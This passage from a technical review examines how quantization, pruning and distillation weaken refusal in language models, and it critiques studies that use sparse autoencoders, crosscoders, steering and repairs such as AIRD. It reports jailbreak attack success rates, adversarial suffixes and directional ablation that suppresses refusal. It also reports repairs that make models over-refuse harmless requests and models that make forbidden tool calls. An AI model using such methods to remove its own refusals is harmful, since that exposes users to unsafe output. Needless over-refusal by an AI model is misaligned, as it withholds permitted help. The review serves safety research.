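The SAE can also exaggerate a small change. Gemma's SAEs set a feature to zero when its strength falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 2, a drop in strength from 2.1 to 1.9 makes the SAE's reading fall from 2.1 to 0. The model's own layers receive the activation directly, without this cutoff, so their input hardly changes.

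The probe results in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* suggest that some of the damage is of this kind. Frozen probes on Gemma 2 2B kept nearly all their accuracy at 4 bits, the precision at which only 12.4% of Duan's features survived. The two studies used different quantizers, and a probe combines many coordinates to make one broad classification, so it can tolerate noise that would distort an individual feature. Still, the 4-bit build's activations evidently separate harmful requests from harmless ones even after most of its SAE features have failed the 0.9 test.

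Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the model still works either. Borobia and colleagues applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B after Wanda had removed half its weights. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance in the activations unexplained, up from 1.1% before pruning, but the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, which means it could no longer predict text.

Training a new SAE on the build avoids the fixed reading frame, but SAEs trained on identical data learn substantially different features if their random starting values, or seeds, differ. Duan attributes this finding to Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). Borobia and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their directions had a cosine similarity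 of at least 0.7. Between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched.

The match rates between original and pruned models were far higher. At 30% pruning, 79.4% of Gemma 2 2B's features matched under Wanda and 21.3% under magnitude pruning. Borobia and colleagues take the gap between these rates and the 1.1–3.9% baseline as proof that they are measuring whether features survive pruning. But they apparently trained both models' SAEs from the same seed, and starting from the same random values may be enough to give two SAEs similar features. A fairer baseline would be the match rate between the original model's SAE and a pruned model's SAE trained from a different seed, which would probably be a few per cent at most.

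A shared seed could also help explain their finding that rare features survive better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B after 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. A feature that rarely fires gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to the same starting point in both SAEs. This can't be the whole explanation, because Duan used a single frozen SAE and also found that frequently firing features were more likely to degrade.

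Borobia and colleagues then asked whether the surviving features are the ones the model relies on. For each model, they chose the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, removed one feature at a time, and measured the change in the model's predictions. The two groups differed by no more than 1.2%, and they concluded that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

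That conclusion may be right, but the test was unlikely to contradict it even if it were wrong. The test removed a feature by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the output with that of the untouched model. The difference therefore seems to include everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, about 36% to 41% of the variance in the original models. In Gemma 3 1B, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for one group and 0.696 for the other, as expected if reconstruction error was much larger than the effect of any single feature. Comparing the reconstruction with and without the feature would isolate that effect.

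### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching separate SAEs by learning one set of features for several models at once. In the standard version, it combines the activations $h_m$ of models $m = 1, \dots, M$ on the same token into one code $z$, then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_m W_m h_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_m = D_m z.$$

Each feature then has one vector per model. If the vector is long in the original and almost zero in the compressed build, the feature exists only in the original. If both vectors are long but point in different directions, compression has supposedly rotated the feature.

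In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a variant of this method on two models that answer questions about images, BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compressed the image-processing parts by either pruning half the weights with Wanda or rounding the weights to 4 bits, and examined the last layer of the image encoder.

| Model | Compression | Features shared with the original | Mean cosine of the shared features |
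|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | Wanda, 50% | 98% | 0.10 |
| BLIP-VQA | 4-bit rounding | 64% | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 92% | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4-bit rounding | 76% | 0.73 |

On this evidence, pruning keeps nearly all the features but rotates and often weakens them, while quantization keeps fewer features but rotates them less. This resembles Chhabra and Khalili's finding that pruning rotated the refusal direction more than quantization did.

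The rotation measured in BLIP-VQA is hard to believe. A mean cosine of 0.10 puts a typical feature almost at a right angle to its old direction. Nobody retrained the later parts of the model to use the new directions, so a rotation that large should have ruined its answers, but accuracy on one set of image questions fell only from 47.5% to 40.8%. The crosscoder may have paired largely unrelated features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of two language-model designs. The crosscoder there classed many features as shared although their directions had cosines near zero, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions. Elluru and colleagues also trained dictionaries of thousands of features on 70% of only 672 image-question samples, and between 24% and 86% of the features never fired.

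The refusal results come from a different model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, and an automatic judge that separated coherent refusals from incoherent output.

| Build | Harmful compliance | Genuine refusal | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 64.2% | 33.9% | 1.9% |
| Wanda, 30% | 64.4% | 31.7% | 3.8% |
| Wanda, 50% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

Pruning half the model reduced genuine refusals the most, but it also reduced harmful compliance, because the model often produced nonsense instead. The 4-bit and 30% pruned versions behaved almost alike. Elluru and colleagues also tried pruning only the 30 components they ranked as most important for refusal. The model then refused 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% when they pruned random components, so the ranking didn't identify components that refusal especially depends on.

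*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* states in its ICML 2026 abstract that the losses of refusal "reflect their underlying representational changes". The study can't support this link because it measured features and refusals in different models.

### Reading small changes in distilled students

Crosscoders have another weakness when two models are nearly identical, as a quantized model and its original usually are. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) encountered this problem while studying student models that learn from a teacher's token-by-token scores on the students' own answers. A student's activations before and after this training differed by only 7–12% of their length. The crosscoder always received both versions' activations together, so it learned the sum of their encoders, $S = W_B + W_O$, but its training did little to determine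 how that sum divides between them. As a result, its readings were unreliable when it received activations from only one version.

Their solution was to put the same student's activation into both student slots and leave the teacher's slot unchanged. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after training, rescaled to a common average length, the input to $\sigma$ changes by

$$S\,(h' - h),$$

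so the undetermined split between the encoders cancels. One could read a quantized build the same way, although Yu and colleagues didn't try it.

In three teacher-student pairs trained on mathematics, distillation did not create new features or transfer those that belonged mainly to the teacher. Over 98% of the frequently used features had firing rates that changed by less than 20%. In one pair, the largest changes were in features for words that steer a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the trained student, and 34% less often in the teacher, than in the student before training.

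The finding that students gained no features calls for some caution. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders tend to miss features exclusive to one model, because shared features reduce the reconstruction error of both. Even so, the result suggests checking how often and how strongly a compressed model uses its features, as well as whether any are missing. These students also stayed the same size, so the experiment doesn't show what a model loses when distillation makes it smaller.

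### From a refusal feature to a lost refusal

None of these studies links a change in a refusal-related feature during compression to the compressed model's failure to refuse. Duan, both Gupte groups, and Borobia and colleagues measured features but not refusal. Elluru and colleagues measured both, but in separate models. Suitable features may already be known. Duan cites *Steering language model refusal with sparse autoencoders* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues, among the studies that steer models through SAE features.

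Kaya's builds would be a good place to test them. A researcher could select the features that affect refusal in the original Qwen2.5-3B and measure their strengths on the 34 prompts where only the 4-bit build produced harmful content. If weaker features caused the change, they should have lost more strength on those prompts than on comparable ones that the build still refused, and the mirror build should show the opposite change. A frozen SAE would be enough for this comparison if a probe or a retrained SAE confirmed that the features had weakened and not just moved. The researcher would then have to restore the lost strength and see whether the refusals return. Yu and colleagues made a comparable edit for mathematics. Adding a specific set of feature changes to a student model raised its accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, but assigning the same changes to shuffled features didn't help.

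## Can putting the direction back prove that its loss was the cause?

If a compressed model complies with harmful requests because its signal along the refusal direction has weakened, strengthening that signal should make it refuse again. Chhabra and Khalili tried this on their pruned Llama models in 2025, with partial success. But strengthening the signal also makes undamaged models refuse more, so it can restore refusal even if the weakened signal wasn't the cause.

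### AIRD, a repair that edits the weights

Chhabra and Khalili call their repair Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction, or AIRD, and presented it at an ICML workshop in July 2025 as *When Compression Breaks Safety, Interpretability Reveals The Fix*. It changes the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, in one layer of the pruned model:

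$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^\top W,$$

where $r$ is the original model's refusal vector from that layer. For any input, this multiplies what the matrix writes along $r$ by $1 + \alpha \lVert r \rVert^2$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $r$ alone. Suppose $r = (3, 4)$, $\alpha = 0.01$, and the matrix would have written (2, 1). The edit adds $0.01 \times 10 \times (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4)$, which raises the projection onto the refusal direction from 2.0 to 2.5.

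AIRD therefore amplifies an existing signal instead of adding a fixed one. If the layer's output has no component along $r$, the edit has no effect, and if the component is negative, the edit makes it more negative. In principle, this should change the model's behavior on harmless prompts less than adding the same vector to every activation would.

Chhabra and Khalili set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for the MLP and 0.02 for attention. The edit's strength depends on the length of $r$, which they don't report. At length 1, the edit would boost the signal by 1–2% in a single layer, which would probably not change many replies. At length 10, it would double what the MLP writes along $r$ and triple what attention writes.

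They report each result as a relative change in attack success. The table converts the main results for Llama 2 into approximate rates after the repair.

| Pruned build | Attack | Original | Pruned | Relative change | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, Align | plain request | 16% | 17% | −41% | 10% |
| Wanda, Align | adversarial suffix | 9% | 13% | −15% | 11% |
| Wanda, Alpaca | plain request | 16% | 17% | −17% | 14% |
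| Wanda, Alpaca | adversarial suffix | 9% | 24% | −41% | 14% |
| Magnitude | plain request | 16% | 60% | −20% | 48% |
| Magnitude | adversarial suffix | 9% | 35% | −14% | 30% |
| Magnitude | sampled replies, chat markers | 0.6% | 1.0% | −40% | 0.6% |
| Magnitude | sampled replies, no chat markers | 27% | 49.6% | +2.4% | 50.8% |

Across both Llama models, attack success fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one (the last row of the table). Some of the falls are tiny in absolute terms. For example, the 40% fall in the magnitude-pruned build is about two replies in 500.

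Some of the Llama 3 figures are inconsistent. For example, the Alpaca build answered 4 of 100 plain requests before the repair, and the reported fall of 33.3% would mean it answered 2.67 afterwards. Either these numbers average several runs or some are in the wrong column.

On five standard tests of reading and reasoning, the repaired builds scored between 2.0 points lower and 1.5 points higher than the unrepaired ones. These tests don't include harmless requests that an overcautious model would turn down, and Chhabra and Khalili report no refusal rates on such requests after the repair. So we don't know whether AIRD restored refusal of harmful requests specifically or made the models refuse more in general.

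### Why a working repair doesn't identify the cause

The Align build is the clearest case. Pruning removed one refusal in 100 plain requests, and AIRD then added seven. At least six of those seven go beyond the net loss, so the repair mostly made the model more cautious than the original. In the magnitude build, pruning removed 44 refusals and AIRD added 12, or 27% of the number lost. Those 12 may be requests that the original refused, or others that the pruned model was already close to refusing. The published rates are not enough to tell which.

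AIRD's results also fit poorly with the explanation that motivated it. Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a change in the refusal direction, with a cosine as low as 0.34 between the old direction and the new one. If the pruned model had switched to the new direction, only about a third of any push along the old one would act along the new one. AIRD amplified the old direction and still worked to some extent, which suggests that the pruned models continued to use it.

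A vector can increase refusal without encoding harm. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of editing activations, includes a refusal vector derived entirely from harmless prompts. Its developers paired each prompt with a refusing and a compliant ending, then extracted the main direction of difference between the two. Adding this vector to every prompt, in the middle half of the layers, produced high refusal rates on harmful requests and noticeably worse results on harmless ones.

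A simple control would be to apply AIRD at the same strength to the unpruned Llama 2. If the attack success rate also fell from 16% to about 10%, the effect in the Align build would not depend on pruning.

### Returning only what compression removed

A better test is the edit described at the start, which gives each prompt back exactly the projection it lost and leaves the rest of the build's activation alone. The result to report is the share of lost refusal that returns,

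$$R = \frac{f_{\text{restored}} - f_{\text{build}}}{f_{\text{original}} - f_{\text{build}}},$$

where $f$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original refuses 90% of them, the build 60% and the restored build 81%. Then $R$ is 21/30, or 70%. An edit of the same length in a random direction brings the build to 63%, so 10% of the loss returns after any disturbance of that size.

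Further swaps show where the rest of the loss went. The refusal rates in this table are also invented.

| Test | Component along the direction | Rest of the activation | Later layers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | original | original | original | 90% |
| Build | build | build | build | 60% |
| Restore the component | original | build | build | 81% |
| Restore everything else | build | original | build | 66% |
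| Restore the whole activation | original | original | build | 87% |
| Insert the error component | build | original | original | 70% |

Restoring the whole activation sets a ceiling on how much restoring the component can recover. Here it recovers all but 3 of the 30 points lost, so the compressed model's later layers still turn a correct activation into a refusal nearly as often as the original's do. The remaining 3 points come from damage in those layers or at other tokens. Restoring everything except the component recovers only 20% of the loss, and inserting the error component into the original model reproduces 20 of the 30 points.

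The insertion test and the test that restores everything else use the same activation, with the component taken from the build and the rest from the original. They differ only in which model finishes the computation, so the gap between 66% and 70% measures how much the build's later layers add to the damage. With this whole pattern, we could reasonably say that most of the lost refusal passed through the refusal direction at this layer.

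Other results would change the conclusion. If the random edits also brought refusal back to about 81%, the direction would have no special role, and the lost refusals would just be unstable. If restoring the whole activation had no effect, the researcher would have to look at later layers or other tokens. If restoring the component worked but inserting the error into the original model did no harm, the weaker signal would matter only in combination with other damage.

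Restoring either the component or the rest of the activation on its own can also recover most of the loss. Suppose a model refuses when its decision margin is above zero, and its margin on some prompt is +0.5 before compression. Compression lowers the margin by 0.4 through the refusal direction and by another 0.4 through other routes, leaving −0.3. Repairing either route raises the margin to +0.1 and brings the refusal back, so each repair seems to recover 100% of the loss. If each route had instead lowered the margin by 0.8, it would be −1.1, and repairing only one would raise it to −0.3. Each repair would seem to recover nothing, although repairing both would bring back the refusal. A recovery of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the direction caused 70% of the loss.

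Recovery also does not show that the fault began in the refusal direction. A compressed model might fail to detect that a request is harmful, which would weaken the refusal signal in its later layers. Restoring that signal would bring back the refusal without fixing the detection. Finding where the loss started would require repeating the test at earlier layers and along a separate harmfulness direction.

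The test also needs activations from both models on the same tokens. Once their replies differ, the original model has no matching activations. Researchers can edit activations only at the prompt tokens, or give both models the same start to the reply, as Kaya did.

### Choosing the controls and the prompts

Comparing the restored direction with a single random one isn't enough. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied jailbreaks that supply the opening of a compliant reply, in a small Qwen model and in Phi-3. Adding a harm direction back brought refusal to 33%. With 24 random directions, refusal ranged from 0 to 60%, with a median of 12%. The harm direction did better than a typical random one, but four of the 24 produced more refusal than it did.

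The same study also replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts, which raised refusal to 100%. In a control, the average from harmless prompts also raised refusal to 100%. Overwriting the activation apparently disrupted the jailbreak regardless of the new content.

The size of the loss matters too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns, based on experiments on arithmetic, that dividing by a small number exaggerates the differences between edits. For example, AIRD's Align build lost one refusal and gained seven, so $R$ would be 700%. A recovery test should therefore use builds with large, well-measured losses and report the counts as well as the share.

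The test should also track individual prompts. In Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B test with a supplied opening, the judge's labels changed from harmless to harmful on 68 prompts and from harmful to harmless on 33. An edit could bring the overall rate back to normal by adding refusals on unrelated prompts, while most of the 68 were still labeled harmful. The repaired model should refuse the same harmful requests as the original and answer the same harmless ones.

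Kaya found that in the same 4-bit build, the refusal projection also fell on jailbreak prompts, where compliance didn't change significantly. A further check is to restore the projection on those prompts, which should have little effect if it is unimportant there. If restoring it makes the build refuse clearly more than the original model, some other change must have been compensating for the loss.

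One could run the insertion test on the weights as well. In the matrices that write into the residual stream, the rounding error $E$ from Kaya's controls splits into two parts:

$$E = \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top E + (I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top)E.$$

A build with only the first part would have only the errors that directly change the activation along the refusal direction. If it reproduced the shift in refusal and a build with only the second part didn't, that would be strong evidence that errors along the direction caused the shift. If the second part reproduced the shift, the direction might still be involved, because later layers can convert errors elsewhere in the activation into a weaker refusal signal.

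### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have copied the refusal component from an original model into its compressed version and measured how much refusal returned. The closest experiments either patch between the two models for abilities other than refusal or restore the refusal signal within a single model.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, tested facts that Llama 3.1 8B recalled but its 4-bit GPTQ build got wrong. They patched the quantized model by copying in the original's whole activation at one layer and token. Doing this in an early layer, at the last token of the fact's subject, made the correct answer much more likely. The rest of the 4-bit model could evidently still use the information. In a 2-bit GPTQ build, the same edit had almost no effect, so the damage there extended to the layers that process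 the fact.

The early position matters because copying the final token's activation near the end of the network practically supplies the original's answer. In an early layer, the build still has to do most of the computation itself. However, the experiment copies a whole activation, with thousands of coordinates, so it shows where a good signal is enough, but not which direction carries it. The choice of facts also matters, because some of a build's errors will be close to being right, and almost any disturbance could correct a few of those.

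Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations to 4 bits and tested whether models could look up a value that appeared earlier in the text. By patching three models, they traced the damage through a few dozen attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. No single head or path carried it. Random noise of the same size passed through the same heads, so the route probably reflects how the models retrieve information more than what rounding does to them. The study also examined whether knowing the route helps to repair the damage.

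Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tried several repairs, with success criteria fixed in advance, and none worked. They steered the affected heads, kept them at 8 bits, corrected the overall scale of the error, and protected the directions that most affected the model's loss. If refusal damage is similarly spread out, restoring one direction may achieve little even if that direction is on the causal path.

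For refusal itself, the closest experiment compares two prompts within the same uncompressed model. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests as ordinary chat, and again with tools available, such as a function that places trades. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden tool call under normal prompting. The projection onto the refusal direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, and within each model a lower projection predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

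Gupta and colleagues then reset the projection to its value in the chat version. This is the single-component restoration that compressed models need. Between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model, and in most models fewer than half did. The models usually stopped calling tools altogether instead of making a safer call. So a signal that predicts failures well can still account for only some of them.

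Part of the shortfall may come from the directions themselves. Ablating a refusal direction should lower refusal, but ablating these lowered it in only three of the models and raised it in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. A failed restoration can therefore mean that the researcher extracted the wrong vector. Comparing an original model with its compressed build is at least cleaner than comparing a chat prompt with a tool prompt, since both models can be given the same tokens.

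*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that vectors used to steer a model's behaviour can also change how easy the model is to jailbreak. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction consistently reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it, which is evidence that the vectors affect jailbreak success in more than one way.

### How reliable is steering?

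Restoration is steering by a different amount for each prompt, so it shares steering's problems. An average effect can hide opposite results. If an edit raises the refusal margin by 1.0 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.6 on the rest, the average change is still +0.2. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem and, according to Varshney, measures how well a fixed steering direction separates real activations.

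The same method can also affect models differently. When Gupta and colleagues added the refusal direction at its natural strength, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 refused harmless requests, while Mistral and Gemma 3 were unaffected. Stronger steering almost eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

Varshney's steering experiment used 250 prompts, five splits of the data, three precisions, four kinds of edit and three strengths, which produced 45,000 replies. All the edits used a direction from the original Qwen2.5-1.5B. Varshney withheld the unvalidated refusal rates and described only two effects, judging them too large for scoring errors to explain. Directional ablation suppressed much of the refusal at every precision. A vector scaled to the length of each activation made the models refuse almost all harmless prompts at strength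 1 and none at strength 4.

Varshney didn't measure the quality of the replies, so the zero at strength 4 may only mean that the models were producing nonsense. In an earlier run, Varshney averaged the effect of this edit over all three strengths and got a negative number, which doesn't describe the effect at any single strength.

The caution about the keyword scorer was justified. In a pilot, it counted responses to 37.5% of harmless prompts as refusals, but most of these were apologies for passages missing from Varshney's first prompt set. Repairing the prompts lowered the rate to 5%.

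Even with a validated scorer, the experiment would measure something different from the restoration test. Varshney measures success as the increase in the refusal rate divided by the largest increase possible, $(f - f_0)/(1 - f_0)$, where $f_0$ and $f$ are the rates before and after the edit. In the invented example, going from 60% to 81% scores 52.5%. This score shows how well the edit induces refusal, but it can't show whether the edit restored something the build had lost, because it doesn't include how often the original refused.

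### Repairs that quantizers learn

Some methods try to keep safety intact while they quantize. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, leave the weights fixed and learn how to rescale and rotate the inputs of each layer before rounding. These transformations would cancel out at full precision, but they change which rounding errors occur. The training objective compares the quantized model's next-token probabilities $p_q$ with those of the chat model, $p_c$, and those of the base model before safety training, $p_b$:

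$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\Vert\, p_q) - 0.75\,\mathrm{KL}(p_b \,\Vert\, p_q).$$

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, so the objective brings the quantized model closer to the chat model on the 500 tokens that the chat model gives the highest probability. It also moves the quantized model further from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most.

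With the new objective, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, with weights and activations at 4 bits. The original model scored 62.6, and OSTQuant, which learns the same kind of transformations for general accuracy, scored 57.5. The new objective avoided about half of OSTQuant's loss, while perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. This agrees with Kaya's evidence that the pattern of the rounding error matters as well as its size. It doesn't show where in the model the error matters, because the method adjusts every layer at once and measures only the final output. It also doesn't show that refusal recovered, because a multiple-choice test can miss a loss of refusal.

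Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use internal directions explicitly in *Q-realign*. They train a linear probe in each layer of a safety-trained model to separate harmful from harmless requests. Then they quantize a fine-tuned copy to 8 bits. They choose how to scale and clip values so that activations on harmless requests stay close to what they were, while those on harmful requests move further to the harmful side of the probe's boundary. For Llama 2 7B, after fine-tuning on data in which 20% of the examples were malicious, the harmful score fell from 50.96% to 10.97%, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task barely changed.

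Here fine-tuning caused the damage and the repair took place during quantization, so the result isn't evidence about what rounding destroys. The main comparison also leaves the unrepaired models at higher precision, so it's hard to separate the probes' effect from that of ordinary 8-bit rounding. Like AIRD, the method can overshoot, because its loss keeps falling as harmful requests move further from the boundary, even past where they were before fine-tuning.

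A narrower version of these methods could give better evidence about cause. A quantizer could choose its rounding to reduce only the error along the refusal direction, $(\hat{r}^\top(x_b - x_o))^2$, in one layer at a time. Control builds would do the same for random directions, with the same number of adjustable values and a similar total error. If refusal survived only when the quantizer protected the refusal direction, and harmless requests got the same answers as before, the location of the repair would be evidence about the cause.
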